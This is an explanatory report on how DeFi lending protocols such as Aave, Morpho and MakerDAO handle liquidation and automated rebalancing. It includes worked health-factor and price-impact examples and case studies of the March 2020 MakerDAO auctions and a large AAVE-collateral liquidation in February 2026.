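# Supervising autonomous rebalancing and liquidation agents in decentralised finance

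## How on-chain lending, liquidation and automated rebalancing work

Decentralised finance (DeFi) is a set of financial services, mainly lending, borrowing and trading, that run as programs on public blockchains without a bank or broker. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. The programs, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out under rules that anyone can read. A protocol is a group of smart contracts that together provide one service, such as a lending market.

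Much of this is automated. Software closes unsafe loans, moves deposits to wherever they earn more, and adjusts the settings of lending markets. In this report, an agent is software that sends or triggers blockchain transactions without a person approving each one. Most agents follow fixed rules, but in a language-model agent, a large language model selects the transaction. An agent's operator is whoever deploys it and is responsible for what it does.

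### Loans secured only by collateral

Aave is the largest lending protocol. Its contracts held about $34 billion in assets in July 2025, half of all the money in DeFi lending, according to *DeFi Lending*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by Chiu and Danisman (2026). Depositors add coins to a pool and earn interest, and borrowers pay interest to take coins out. A borrower is just a blockchain address, so nobody can check a credit history or sue. Collateral is the protocol's only protection, so every loan must be overcollateralised, meaning the borrower locks up assets worth more than the loan.

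Some people borrow less than they already own because they want dollars without selling their ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Many others do it for leverage. Chiu and Danisman traced borrowers who swap the borrowed coins for more of the collateral asset, deposit that, borrow again and repeat. These loops make up a significant share of borrowing on Aave, particularly among large users, and they leave the borrower much more exposed when prices fall.

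A smart contract cannot look up a price by itself, so it relies on an oracle, a contract or service that supplies asset prices. Morpho, another lending protocol, multiplies the amount of collateral by the oracle's price and uses the result in every later safety check. If the price is too high, unsafe loans pass as safe and nobody can liquidate them. According to Morpho's *Security Considerations for Vault Curators*, if the oracle returns no price, new borrowing and liquidation both stop, but borrowers can still repay and lenders can still withdraw whatever cash the market holds.

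The safety check itself is one fraction, the health factor:

health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

The liquidation threshold is the highest share of the collateral's value that the debt may reach. Aave's token holders vote to set one for each asset. Aave's *Health Factor* gives the example of a user who deposits $10,000 of ether with a threshold of 80% and borrows $6,000 of GHO, a token meant to hold the value of one dollar. The health factor is the collateral's value times the threshold, divided by the debt, so here it is 8,000 ÷ 6,000, or 1.33. Anyone may liquidate the loan if the health factor falls below 1. The collateral can lose a share of its value equal to 1 − 1 ÷ health factor before reaching that point, which is 25% in this example and less than 5% for a leveraged borrower with a health factor of 1.05.

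### One liquidation, worked through

Anyone can act as a liquidator, though in practice nearly all are bots. A liquidator repays part or all of an unsafe loan and receives collateral worth more than the repayment. The excess is called the liquidation bonus. For ether on Aave it is about 5%, according to the crypto news outlet The Block, and a portion of it goes to Aave's treasury. Aave limits a liquidator to repaying half the debt while the health factor is above 0.95 and the debt and collateral are each at least $2,000. At 0.95 or below, a liquidator may repay all of it.

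Applied to the $6,000 loan, those rules give the following:

| Fall in ether | Collateral | Health factor | What a liquidator may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | 1.33 | Nothing |
| 25% | $7,500 | 1.00 | Nothing yet; any further fall opens the loan |
| 27% | $7,300 | 0.97 | Repay up to $3,000, take $3,150 of ether |
| 30% | $7,000 | 0.93 | Repay all $6,000, take $6,300 |
| 37% | $6,300 | 0.84 | Repay all $6,000, take everything |
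| 45% | $5,500 | 0.73 | Repay about $5,240, take everything; about $760 stays unpaid |

The system works well after a 27% fall. The borrower loses $150 and keeps $4,150 of ether against $3,000 of debt, which brings the health factor back to 1.11. A 45% fall creates bad debt, meaning debt left over when the collateral cannot cover the loan, and the lenders bear it. Bad debt can also arise between falls of 37% and 40%, when the collateral is worth more than the debt but less than the debt plus the bonus, because a liquidator who wants the full bonus leaves some of the loan unpaid.

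Liquidators therefore have a window that opens when a loan reaches the threshold and closes when the collateral is worth only the debt plus the bonus. Between those points, the price can fall by a further 1 − threshold × (1 + bonus), which is 16% in the example. Morpho's *Liquidation* describes a market with an 86% threshold and a 5% bonus, which gives just under 10%. Morpho's rules also differ in that a loan is open to liquidation at a health factor of exactly 1, and the first liquidator to act may repay the whole debt at once. In Morpho's worked example, a liquidator repays $87,000, takes $91,350 of collateral and makes $4,350 before costs.

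Liquidators act only for that profit. No employee of Aave or Morpho has the job of closing bad loans, and a liquidator still has to sell the collateral it takes, which may push the price down. Mostly this has worked. Aave has had nearly 295,000 liquidations worth over $3.3 billion since its launch, according to Aave Labs' *Aave V4's New Liquidation Engine*, and Chiu and Danisman found no bad debt on the main version of Aave on Ethereum in 2024. They also found that liquidations arrive in waves, when collateral prices drop sharply, and that borrowers lose 10–30% of the liquidated value once the missed recovery in price is included. Demand for liquidators is therefore lowest in calm months and peaks within hours, so an average over a good year is a poor guide to how well liquidation works on a bad day.

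### When a pool runs low

Utilisation is the share of a lending pool's deposits that is out on loan. If depositors have put in $100 million and borrowers hold $90 million, utilisation is 90% and only $10 million is available to withdraw. At 100%, nobody can withdraw until a borrower repays or someone makes a new deposit.

Lending protocols defend against this with the interest rate. Chiu and Danisman describe how Aave raises rates by formula as utilisation rises, to attract deposits and discourage borrowing. The usual curve has a kink. It climbs gently up to a target and then very steeply. With made-up but plausible numbers, suppose the target is 90%, the borrowing rate there is 5% a year, and the rate at full utilisation is 65%. Then:

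- up to the target, rate = 5% × (utilisation ÷ 90%)
- above it, rate = 5% + 60% × (utilisation − 90%) ÷ 10%

An increase in utilisation from 85% to 90% adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the borrowing rate, while an increase from 90% to 95% adds thirty percentage points. The jump is deliberate, because lenders need the last tenth of the pool as cash for withdrawals.

The new rate is expensive for borrowers, but the added interest lowers their health factor slowly. At 65% a year, a loan with a health factor of 1.05 takes about four weeks to reach 1 from interest alone, while a price fall can take it there in minutes. Someone running a leveraged loop starts losing money at once, because the position now pays far more in interest than it earns. Even a very high rate won't refill the pool if borrowers are unable to repay.

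### Vaults and who may do what in them

Many depositors put money into a vault, a contract that pools deposits and places them in lending markets or other strategies, rather than choosing markets themselves. A vault adds a second layer to the liquidity problem, because withdrawals depend on cash in both the vault and the markets beneath it. ChainSecurity's *SparkDAO PermissionlessSLLWithdrawals Audit*, a review of code for the Spark protocol's savings vaults, describes vaults that place most of their assets elsewhere and keep only a working buffer, so a direct withdrawal larger than the buffer fails.

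Several roles usually share control of a vault, each a blockchain address that a person, a committee or a program may hold. The owner has the widest authority and appoints the curator, the firm that chooses which markets the vault may use and sets a cap on each. The allocator moves money among the approved markets within those caps. Operators hand this role to software more often than the others.

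The word "guardian" has two nearly opposite meanings. In Morpho's first generation of vaults, the guardian can cancel a change that is waiting to take effect, but it cannot invest anything. On Aera, a vault platform that the curator Gauntlet uses, the guardian sends transactions. *Building Risk-Aware AI Agents for Vault Curation* (He and Chitra, 2026) explains that an Aera guardian can carry out only the actions that the vault's human owner has authorised in advance, down to the individual function call.

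The curator and allocator roles can also interact in ways that lose depositors' money, even when both follow the rules. Important changes by a curator go through a timelock, a compulsory wait between announcement and execution, during which the allocator keeps working. Morpho warns curators of its newer vaults about this risk when they remove an adapter, the contract that links a vault to a market. If a curator schedules the removal without first setting the caps to zero, an allocator can keep sending money through the adapter. When the removal executes, the depositors permanently lose those funds.

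### Four kinds of agent

Liquidation bots are the simplest to classify. They spend their operator's own money, or money they borrow for the length of one transaction, and they have no authority over anyone's loan until its health factor drops far enough. Aave describes liquidation as highly competitive, since a bot has to track positions and oracle prices and get its transaction in before the others. The bots follow fixed rules, checking whether a loan is open to liquidation and whether the bonus exceeds the cost. The main danger for the protocol is that they fail to liquidate eligible loans.

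A protective bot works for the borrower, repaying some of the debt before a liquidator can. The user first authorises a contract to manage the loan. DeFi Saver, which offers such a bot, expresses loan safety as a percentage, with liquidation at 100%. Its standard protection on Aave checks the loan every minute, acts when the figure drops below 105%, and repays enough to raise it to 110%. For the $6,000 loan above, the bot acts when the ether is worth $7,875 and must sell $1,000 of it to pay down the debt. That is a third of what a liquidator would have repaid at a 27% fall, and the borrower pays no liquidation bonus.

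It is harder to say how well this works in a real crash. The Block reports 382 such repayments between 25 January and 9 February 2026, and repeats DeFi Saver's own claim that it protected $446 million of collateral with no liquidations among its covered users. The article is favourable to the product, and its account of the costs looks incomplete. In the transaction it showcases, the bot sold ether worth $1.965 million, repaid $1.905 million and charged a fee of $5,896, which the article treats as the whole cost. That leaves about $54,000 unexplained. Some of it may come from poor execution, and some from pricing the two amounts at different moments.

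Most protective bots use fixed triggers like this one. Spadea and Seneviratne (2026), in *From Risk to Rescue*, argue that these triggers often fire too late when prices move fast, and propose an agent that estimates how soon a liquidation is likely. If the chance of liquidation within seven days is 50%, the agent scores the loan at 7 ÷ 0.5, or fourteen days, and compares this with the same score for the user's ordinary behaviour, such as repaying or depositing. It then looks for the smallest repayment or deposit that removes the danger. The predictor is a statistical model trained on past transactions, not a fixed rule or a language model. In tests on 4,882 high-risk user profiles, they report that the agent saved loans that fixed triggers did not and never made one worse. The tests used a simulator that replays history, so the agent's own trades could not move the market.

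Allocators and yield optimisers control other people's deposits. According to the trading firm Keyrock's *Onchain Asset Management*, they date from 2020, when Yearn Finance used smart contracts to automate moving money between protocols such as Aave and Compound in search of the best rate. Their logic is still mostly fixed. They compare rates and move money within set caps. An allocator can put a whole vault into a bad market without making any trade that looks unusual, because it is designed to supply money to the market that pays the most.

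Risk agents change a lending protocol's parameters, such as interest rates or price caps, within limits that governance has set, but they hold no money. Aave's risk agents use formulas. Each change affects every loan in a market at once, so a small numerical error can do more harm than the same error in any single trading bot.

Language models have so far played a peripheral role in these systems. Gauntlet's in-house agent, Aria, uses one. He and Chitra report that it has triaged over 450 risk alerts since early 2026, separating those that will resolve on their own from those that a person should look at. Changes it proposes to production systems need one or two human approvals before they take effect, so Aria falls just outside the definition of an agent given above. Gauntlet intends to widen its permissions gradually. Some consumer products also plan transactions from a typed request, though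 Spadea and Seneviratne note that these usually ask for confirmation before executing. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data to 1 September 2026, counts 185 projects offering what the industry calls "DeFAI" agents for trading and portfolio management. The average project's token has a market value of about $5 million, which reflects how investors value the project and doesn't show how much money its agents handle.

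### How much money is under automated management

Every loan on Aave or Morpho depends on liquidation bots, so in one sense all of this lending is automated. There is no good estimate yet of how much money software actively moves around, because nobody keeps a register and operators have reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal their automation.

The most recent counts come from ASPERN, an anonymous, self-described independent website that reads public blockchain data. In late November 2026 it tracked 4,091 vaults holding $12.42 billion. It reported signs of automated execution in 356 vaults whose operators had not declared any, and these held $4.68 billion. Another 2,392 vaults had either declared themselves automated or sat on a platform built for running software, and held a total of $669,400. The first group averages about $13 million a vault and the second about $280.

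Those numbers rest on inference. The August 2026 version of ASPERN's *Methodology* ranks membership of a platform for automated strategies first, then the timing of trades (steady activity through the night, orders at exact clock times), then the vault's name, which it rates as weak evidence. The November counts may rest on a different version. None of these signs distinguishes a language model from a simple script, or shows whether a person set the target that the script executes. The totals also include trading vaults that do no lending.

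The figures also depend heavily on coverage and definition. In August, ASPERN's *The independent record of which machines can actually manage money* classed $44 million out of $3.85 billion as agent-managed, or 1.1%. Three months later, the undeclared group alone was 38% of a total three times as large. This hundredfold difference arose because ASPERN looked at more vaults and classified them differently, not because automation grew that much.

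The gap between the groups would still be large if ASPERN were wrong about nine-tenths of the undeclared money. The remaining $468 million would be ten times ASPERN's August figure and about 700 times what the declared vaults held in November. It seems fairly safe to say that far more money sits under automation that nobody advertises than under products sold as agents, but the $4.68 billion figure seems too uncertain to quote as a measurement. Gauntlet alone reports a mandate over more than $1.5 billion in supplied assets, with people approving its language-model agent's changes. ASPERN's public counts don't show which group such a firm falls into.

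### Blocks, finality and the public queue

A blockchain processes transactions in batches called blocks. Ethereum adds a block about every twelve seconds, and Base, a cheaper network that settles on Ethereum, adds one about every two. A transaction can contain several steps that either all succeed or all fail, which makes flash loans possible. In a flash loan, a bot can borrow millions without collateral, use the money and return it within a single transaction. If the bot cannot return the money, none of the steps take effect. Liquidators and protective bots therefore don't need capital of their own.

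Once the network has confirmed a transaction, nobody can reverse it. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, lists this first among the reasons connecting an agent to a blockchain is more dangerous than connecting it to an ordinary web service. Anyone who can sign with the cryptographic key can also move the funds, whether that is the operator, the operator's software or a thief.

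Transactions often wait in a public queue before they take effect, where other bots can read them and pay to have their own placed just before or after. If an agent is about to make a large purchase, someone can buy first and sell to it at the higher price. Liquidators can use the same practice to place a liquidation directly after the oracle update that pushes a loan's health factor below 1, in the same block, which leaves the borrower no time to react to the new price. Borrowers who act earlier can still be liquidated if the network is too congested to confirm their transactions in time. Spadea and Seneviratne cite an analysis of one crash in which this happened to 18 Aave loans whose owners had already sent more collateral.

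### Damage time and response time

Damage time and response time let us compare failures as different as a bad price and a bad vote. Damage time runs from a faulty action to the last loss it causes. Response time runs from the same action to the step that stops its effects, and includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. Supervision limits a loss only if the response comes before all the damage is done.

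The stages of an operator's response differ widely in length. A monitor that checks once a minute can detect a problem five Ethereum blocks late. Requiring two people to approve a change adds the time it takes to reach them. Morpho recommends that curators set a timelock of three days, or 21,600 Ethereum blocks, for new markets. A faster alarm does not help an operator whose remedy must wait for that timelock to expire.

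The speed of the damage varies just as much. If a faulty price lets someone drain a pool, the damage may start and finish within one block, too quickly for any person to respond, and only a limit already in the code can help. If a wrong interest rate drives lenders away over several days, a person who reads one alert each morning can still save most of the money.

Comparing response time with the recorded damage time can mislead, because a successful intervention stops the losses and so shortens the damage time. Response time should instead be compared with how long the losses would have continued if nobody had intervened, which has to be estimated. Losses are also seldom spread evenly over time. If nine-tenths of the money is lost in the first minute and the rest over a week, an operator who intervenes after an hour acts days before the losses would have ended but saves less than a tenth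 of the money.

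## MakerDAO, March 2020: liquidation auctions with almost no bidders

On 12 and 13 March 2020, a few bots bought about $8.3 million of ether from the lending protocol MakerDAO for almost nothing, without breaking the protocol's rules. MakerDAO auctioned the collateral behind unsafe loans, and for hours at a time almost nobody else was bidding. Every bot in this case was programmed with fixed rules.

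### How an auction was supposed to work

MakerDAO lends Dai, a token meant to hold the value of one dollar, and creates the Dai when a borrower locks up collateral. For ether, the collateral had to be worth at least 150% of the debt. Below that, anyone could start a liquidation. Aave pays liquidators a fixed bonus, but MakerDAO left the price to competition between them. Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, reconstructed the process from blockchain records:

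1. The protocol takes the collateral, adds a 13% penalty to the debt, and offers the ether in lots of up to 50.
2. Liquidators bid rising amounts of Dai for the whole lot until someone offers the full debt plus the penalty.
3. They then compete by accepting less and less ether for that same sum. Whatever ether is left goes back to the borrower.
4. The auction closes when ten minutes pass without a better bid.

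A hypothetical loan of 5,000 Dai against 50 ether becomes unsafe when ether drops below $150. At $140, the collateral is worth $7,000, and the auction has to raise 5,650 Dai. With several bidders, the winner might settle for 42 ether, worth $5,880, and make $230, while the borrower gets 8 ether back. A lone bidder can instead offer the smallest sum the contract accepts, a billionth of a billionth of a Dai, and win all 50 ether after ten minutes. The borrower then gets nothing, and 5,000 Dai remain in circulation with no collateral behind them.

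The ten-minute limit was itself a choice. An opinion piece in CoinDesk reports that MakerDAO had earlier cut it from three days.

### Four bidders and 4,447 auctions

Ether fell 43% on 12 March, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. As people rushed to sell, repay loans or add collateral, the queue of transactions grew and users bid up the fee for a place in a block. The average fee that day was more than six times the usual level, and in the worst hours it was far higher.

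The congestion also delayed MakerDAO's oracle updates beyond the hour that the protocol builds in to give borrowers time to react. At one point the oracle gave $166 when ether traded at around $130. Some borrowers used the extra time to rescue their loans. When the update arrived, the oracle's price dropped by over 20% in one step. Protective bots such as DeFi Saver's, which relied on that price, couldn't save many of their users, because the loans went straight from above the bots' triggers to below 150%.

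Thousands of auctions then opened within hours. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts 4,447, from around 1,200 loans, and reports that about four liquidators were active, some running several bots. The Maker Foundation, which supported the protocol's development, ran one of the four, and technical faults kept it from bidding for several hours. Another ran out of Dai and also stopped bidding for hours. The other two placed the near-zero bids.

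Bidders could easily run out of Dai. Nearly 800 auctions ended in the busiest hour, and if each had required 5,650 Dai, as in the example, honest bidders would have needed about 4.5 million Dai for that hour. A bidder's Dai stays locked until someone outbids it or the auction ends, and the winner then has to sell the ether to bid again. Exchanges were slow, and Dai was so scarce that it traded as high as $1.13.

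Most of the technical faults involved fees. Kjaeer describes bots that underestimated the going fee and never checked whether their bids had gone through. Ethereum processes each address's transactions in numbered order, so if the network dropped a bid because its fee was too low, later bids from the same address could get stuck behind the missing number, however high their fees. The Foundation's own bot had no proper strategy for setting fees until its developers added one on 13 March.

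Someone may have deliberately worsened the congestion. Kjaeer relays an analysis in which attackers flooded the queue with cheap transactions and replaced them many times a minute, which misled the bots' fee estimates. MakerDAO said there was not enough evidence to confirm or rule out an attack. Either way, the auctions were fragile because they lasted ten minutes and had at most two working honest bidders.

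Kjaeer measured how many ether auctions raised the full debt plus the penalty:

| Period | Auctions | Raised the full amount |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2019 to 11 March 2020 | 626 | 96.8% |
| 12–13 March | 4,094 | 29.6% |
| 14–16 March | 102 | 61.8% |
| 17 March to 17 November | 356 | 100% |

CoinDesk cites a count by the research team whiterabbit, which found that collateral sold for nothing in 1,462 of 3,994 liquidations, at a cost of $8.325 million. If the two counts are comparable, bids of zero explain only about half of the failures, and the rest ended on bids that were above zero but too low. The failures came in bursts. Between 3 and 4 p.m. on 12 March, at least three-quarters of auctions ended near zero. Prices were reasonable from 5 to 11 p.m., but between 1 and 2 a.m. at least half ended near zero again.

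### Seeing the problem without being able to fix it

MakerDAO's contributors already knew the main facts when they held a public call on 12 March, according to the call's published summary, *Episode 77* (2020). One bidder was paying very high fees and offering close to zero, nobody was bidding against it, and the auctions closed after ten minutes.

They could not change the auctions that day, because any change to the contracts had to wait 24 hours. One participant suggested a minimum price of perhaps 50% of the market price. A colleague replied that they could write this quickly but it might come too late for this crisis. He was probably right, because even a fix approved during the call would have taken effect after the last of the bad hours in Kjaeer's data. The group also discussed an emergency shutdown of the whole protocol, which one speaker called catastrophic.

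The only remaining remedy that needed no vote was to bid in the auctions. The contributors tried to get more bots running, but this was hard to do in an afternoon. A trader on the call said his firm didn't run a liquidation bot because the instructions weren't much help.

The shortfall came to about 5.4 million Dai. Under MakerDAO's rules, holders of its voting token, MKR, bear such losses because the protocol covers them by creating new MKR and auctioning it for Dai, which dilutes existing holdings. By 29 March it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, or about 253 Dai each. Each bidder needed 50,000 Dai to take part. The Block (2020) concluded from the data that the Maker Foundation appeared to have won all of the first 33 auctions, which the Foundation denied.

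Borrowers lost as much as $2.5 million in ether that a working auction would have returned to them, and they got no compensation, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020).

MakerDAO first raised the maximum lot from 50 to 500 ether, so liquidators needed fewer transactions but up to ten times as much cash for each. It also extended the ten-minute limit to six hours, which gave honest bidders time to arrive but, as Kjaeer points out, locked up their Dai for much longer. MakerDAO later capped the debt under auction at 20 million Dai. The perfect record after 17 March is weak evidence that these changes would have worked in another crash, because there were fewer than half as many auctions in those eight months as in the busiest hour of 12 March.

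### How many liquidators are there?

Before the crash, the usual figures looked good. Nearly all auctions raised the full amount. Outside the two bad days, half of all auctions fetched more than 97% of the market price. These prices were excellent for borrowers but left liquidators a margin of under 3% before costs, which Kjaeer suspects kept newcomers away. If so, the high prices also reduced the cash available for bidding in a crash.

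The number of participants over a long period is also a poor guide to how many will bid in a given auction. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) covers every liquidation on MakerDAO, Aave, Compound and dYdX over the two years to April 2021. Together, these protocols made up more than 85% of lending on Ethereum. The study treats each blockchain address as one liquidator and finds 2,011 of them behind 28,138 liquidations, with 140 on MakerDAO. Yet the average MakerDAO auction drew only 1.99 bidders, and on the day of the March 2020 crash there were about four liquidators in total.

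Liquidations and profits were unevenly spread across addresses. The most active address carried out 2,482 liquidations, almost 9% of the total, and made $742,000. The most profitable address made $5.84 million from 112 liquidations. MakerDAO's liquidators earned $13.13 million in March 2020, about a fifth of what liquidators made on all four protocols over two years.

*A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (Kamat, 2026) reports the newest market shares. The top five liquidators carried out 46% of 18,750 liquidations on the main Ethereum version of Aave. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, was 0.071, which is about what fourteen liquidators with equal shares would give. These figures pool 2023, 2024 and part of 2026, with no data for 2025, so they don't describe the current market on its own. They also count liquidations regardless of size,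 so the top five's share of the money could be quite different.

In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) finds that the number of active liquidator addresses on Ethereum grew by a third between late 2024 and late 2026, a period when AI tools made trading bots cheaper to write. The top fifty addresses still made two-thirds of the trades, though that figure also includes arbitrage and other strategies. Wu also argues that language models can't make the live decisions in this kind of trading, because a call to a model takes seconds and a winning bot has to respond in milliseconds. The models help write the bots, which still run on fixed rules.

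Turnout on a bad day is the more useful number, and Sevim and Torres (2026) provide some evidence on it in *Signals and Spoils*. They studied Aave on 10 October 2025, which they describe as the largest day of liquidations by dollar value in crypto's history, and found 53 distinct liquidators on Base alone. That is a far better turnout than MakerDAO's four, even if some firms used several addresses.

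On Base and two similar networks, 57% of the liquidators were speculative, meaning they sent many copies of a transaction hoping one would land right after a price update. Most copies achieve nothing but still take up block space and raise fees, roughly the conditions that disabled the honest bots in 2020. On Ethereum, Aave's liquidators could instead bid in a private, sealed auction for the right to act on a price update. This removes most of the public race, but it probably also makes it harder for outsiders to see how many other liquidators were ready to step in.

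### Falling prices instead of rising bids

MakerDAO eventually replaced its auctions with Dutch ones, in which the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. ChainSecurity reviewed the new code and noted that a liquidator can now buy and pay within a single block. Liquidators can therefore use flash loans and no longer need a stock of Dai.

Suppose the 50 ether from the earlier example go on sale at $168 each, 20% above the market price of $140, and the asking price falls by 1% a minute. It reaches the market price after about 18 minutes. A liquidator who wants a 3% margin buys at around minute 21 and needs only about 41.5 ether to cover the 5,650 Dai. If nobody buys, selling all 50 ether would no longer cover the full penalty after around minute 40, or the debt after around minute 52.

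In the old auction, a low bid won unless a second bidder answered it. The new auction can work with only one buyer, provided that buyer thinks someone else might buy first, because waiting for a lower price risks losing a profitable purchase. The operator can also see trouble early. If lots usually sell at minute 21 and one is still unsold at minute 30, the operator has about 20 minutes to find a buyer, or buy the lot itself, before the protocol loses money.

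| Design | Who sets the price | Own cash needed | If only one liquidator turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising bids (MakerDAO in 2020) | Competing bidders | Yes | It can pay almost nothing |
| Fixed bonus (Aave) | The protocol's rules | No | It gets the usual bonus |
| Falling price (MakerDAO later) | The first buyer to accept | No | It can wait for a lower price |

A fixed bonus is the design best suited to a lone liquidator, since waiting doesn't improve the terms. *A Cross-Chain Event-Driven Data Infrastructure for Aave Protocol Analytics and Applications* (2025) credits Aave's fixed formula with keeping bad debt near zero, even under extreme stress, though other safeguards may have helped. But a fixed bonus doesn't adjust to conditions, so it can be too generous or, when fees rise, too small. Qin and colleagues found that fixed-bonus protocols favoured liquidators over borrowers because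 they let liquidators take more collateral than necessary. The same study found 350 unsafe loans on Compound in April 2021 that were not worth liquidating at a cost of $100 each. In a falling-price auction, the discount grows until it covers the fee, unless the whole loan is worth less than the fee.

Auctions with falling prices still have problems. A liquidator that knows it has no competitors can wait for the price to drop and profit almost as much as those who bid zero did. A price floor would prevent this, but the collateral would then stay unsold. Somebody also has to start each auction, and since doing so no longer gives an advantage in the bidding, MakerDAO had to add a separate reward for it. Network congestion can still block both the purchase and the price update. A liquidator using a flash loan has to sell enough of the ether for Dai within the same transaction to repay it, so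 a shortage of buyers on the exchanges can stop a liquidation, just as a shortage of Dai did in 2020.

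## A 28-million-dollar liquidation in February 2026: how an agent's trade moves the price

On 5 February 2026, during a market-wide fall, a large loan on Aave became eligible for liquidation. Its collateral was AAVE, the protocol's own voting token, and made up about 2% of all AAVE in existence. MakerDAO's auctions had failed because almost nobody bid. This time liquidators took part, but the exchanges couldn't absorb that much AAVE. Liquidators took it in small pieces for two hours, and later one trading firm took more than half of the total at once. The bots in this case and the others below follow fixed rules.

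### Ten liquidations in under four hours

Chaos Labs (2026), a risk firm that advised Aave on its settings, published the list of transactions. At twelve seconds a block, they ran like this:

| Time after the first | Liquidations | AAVE seized | Debt repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 3 | $2.14 million | $2.01 million |
| 0:25 | 1 | $1.48 million | $1.38 million |
| 1:30 to 1:33 | 3 | $2.52 million | $2.36 million |
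| 1:53 to 1:57 | 2 | $2.49 million | $2.33 million |
| 3:41 | 1 | $10.82 million | $10.14 million |
| Total | 10 | $19.45 million | $18.22 million |

The $28.4 million usually given as the value of this loan's collateral was more likely its debt. The Block describes the loan as backed by 355,093 AAVE worth about $28.4 million. But a summary of its article *Loan backed by 2.3% of AAVE supply hit by cascading liquidations* says AAVE had fallen to around $104, and at that price the tokens were worth $37 million. The first nine liquidations repaid $8.1 million, and the tenth repaid $10.1 million. If the tenth repaid half of the remaining debt, which is the usual maximum for a loan just below the threshold, the debt started at 8.1 + 2 × 10.1, or about $28.4 million. Chaos Labs also puts the early liquidations at 2–6% of the position each, which fits a debt of that size but not one of $18 million,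 the total if the tenth had paid off the loan. On this reading, the last liquidation made the loan safe again without paying it off.

The Block's article promotes DeFi Saver's protective bot. It carries no sponsorship notice, so it is unclear whether DeFi Saver paid for it. The liquidation sizes it gives match the blockchain record, except that the $10.1 million for the last one is the debt repaid, not the collateral taken.

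A bot would normally repay half of a loan like this in one transaction. Chaos Labs found too little AAVE trading on-chain for that, so the loan was liquidated in pieces, most of them between $0.5 million and $1.5 million. After most of these, the health factor rose above 1 again, and liquidation stopped until the price fell further. With $37 million of collateral and $28.4 million of debt, the liquidation threshold works out at about 77%, and repaying 5% of the debt raises the health factor only to about 1.01. Another 1% fall in the price of AAVE makes the loan eligible for liquidation again.

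Wintermute, a trading firm, made the last liquidation and kept the AAVE instead of selling it directly on exchanges. The tokens then seem to have gone to a desk that arranges private sales, though Chaos Labs inferred this from transfer patterns. It calls the purchase atypical, because most liquidators avoid holding collateral whose price may keep falling. It doesn't say whether a person at Wintermute approved the trade.

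The problem was foreseeable, since the borrower first deposited AAVE in 2024 and the size of the loan and the depth of the exchanges were public throughout. On the day, AAVE had to fall about 18% below the price at which liquidation began before lenders were at risk, but Aave's operators had no way to speed up the sale. They needed a buyer willing to hold $10 million of AAVE, and the time to find one, or to cap the loan, was in the months before.

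### How a sale moves the price in a pool

Most liquidation bots sell on decentralised exchanges, where the other side of the trade is a pool of two tokens. The simplest type is the constant-product pool, which keeps the two reserves multiplied together at a fixed number. Suppose the pool holds x AAVE and y dollars, and someone sells it D more AAVE. The pool pays out just enough dollars to keep the product at x × y:

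- dollars left in the pool = x × y ÷ (x + D)
- dollars paid to the seller = y − x × y ÷ (x + D) = y × D ÷ (x + D)
- average price per token sold = y ÷ (x + D)

The price before the sale was y ÷ x, so the seller receives on average x ÷ (x + D) of the starting price. The pool's new price is the dollars left divided by the tokens it now holds, which equals (x ÷ (x + D))² times the starting price. The drop from the starting price to the new price is the price impact. It depends only on the size of the sale relative to the reserve, so x and D can both be measured in dollars at the starting price.

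Now take a liquidator with a bonus of b. For collateral worth D it repays D ÷ (1 + b) of debt. If it sells everything in the pool, it breaks even when

x ÷ (x + D) = 1 ÷ (1 + b), or D = b × x

and it loses money on anything larger. With a 5% bonus and $10 million of the collateral token in the pool, ignoring fees:

| Collateral sold | Average price received | Fall in pool price | Liquidator's profit |
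|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 99.0% | 2.0% | $3,800 |
| $250,000 | 97.6% | 4.8% | $5,800 |
| $500,000 | 95.2% | 9.3% | $0 |
| $1,000,000 | 90.9% | 17.4% | −$43,300 |

A liquidator could take at most $500,000, but a sensible one takes about half that, because profit peaks when the pool's price has fallen to what the liquidator paid per token. Every token sold after that loses money.

Fees reduce these figures further. *Systemic Fragility in Decentralized Markets* (Lehar and Parlour, 2022) studies liquidators on Aave and Compound, including those that use flash loans and must therefore sell the collateral at once. In an example from May 2022, a bot repaid 39,330 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, and received 22.80 ether. It sold 21.50 ether to recover the USDT, paid 0.85 in network fees, almost two-thirds of the margin, and kept 0.45, about $879.

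The liquidators of the AAVE loan received collateral worth 6.75% more than the debt they repaid. At that bonus, selling the largest of the early pieces, worth $1.48 million, into a single pool breaks even only if the pool holds at least $22 million of AAVE. For Wintermute's $10.8 million piece, the pool would have had to hold $160 million. In the $22 million pool, Wintermute would have received about $7.2 million for its AAVE after repaying $10.1 million of debt, and the pool's price would have dropped by 55%.

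On real exchanges, a bot can split a sale across several pools. Newer pools also let depositors concentrate their money near the current price, so depth can be good for the first few percent of price movement and then run out. According to Chaos Labs, most liquidators in February sold AAVE for ether or staked ether. Those tokens were falling along with AAVE, so the pools that traded them for AAVE stayed roughly in balance, while prices in the pools that traded AAVE for dollar tokens often lagged.

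When a borrower had posted several kinds of collateral, liquidators often avoided the problem by taking the dollar tokens. This is convenient for the liquidator, but it leaves the loan backed more heavily by the collateral that is hardest to sell.

### When one liquidation triggers another

The oracle determines whether the 9.3% fall in the example harms other borrowers. If the protocol takes its price from that one pool, the fall immediately lowers the health factor of every loan backed by the same collateral, and any health factor below 1.10 drops below 1. Liquidators then sell more collateral into the pool, where the price has already fallen.

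Aave uses oracles that combine prices from many exchanges. When a pool trades 9.3% below the rest of the market, arbitrage bots buy there and sell elsewhere until the prices match again. If most trading in the token happens elsewhere, the oracle price hardly moves.

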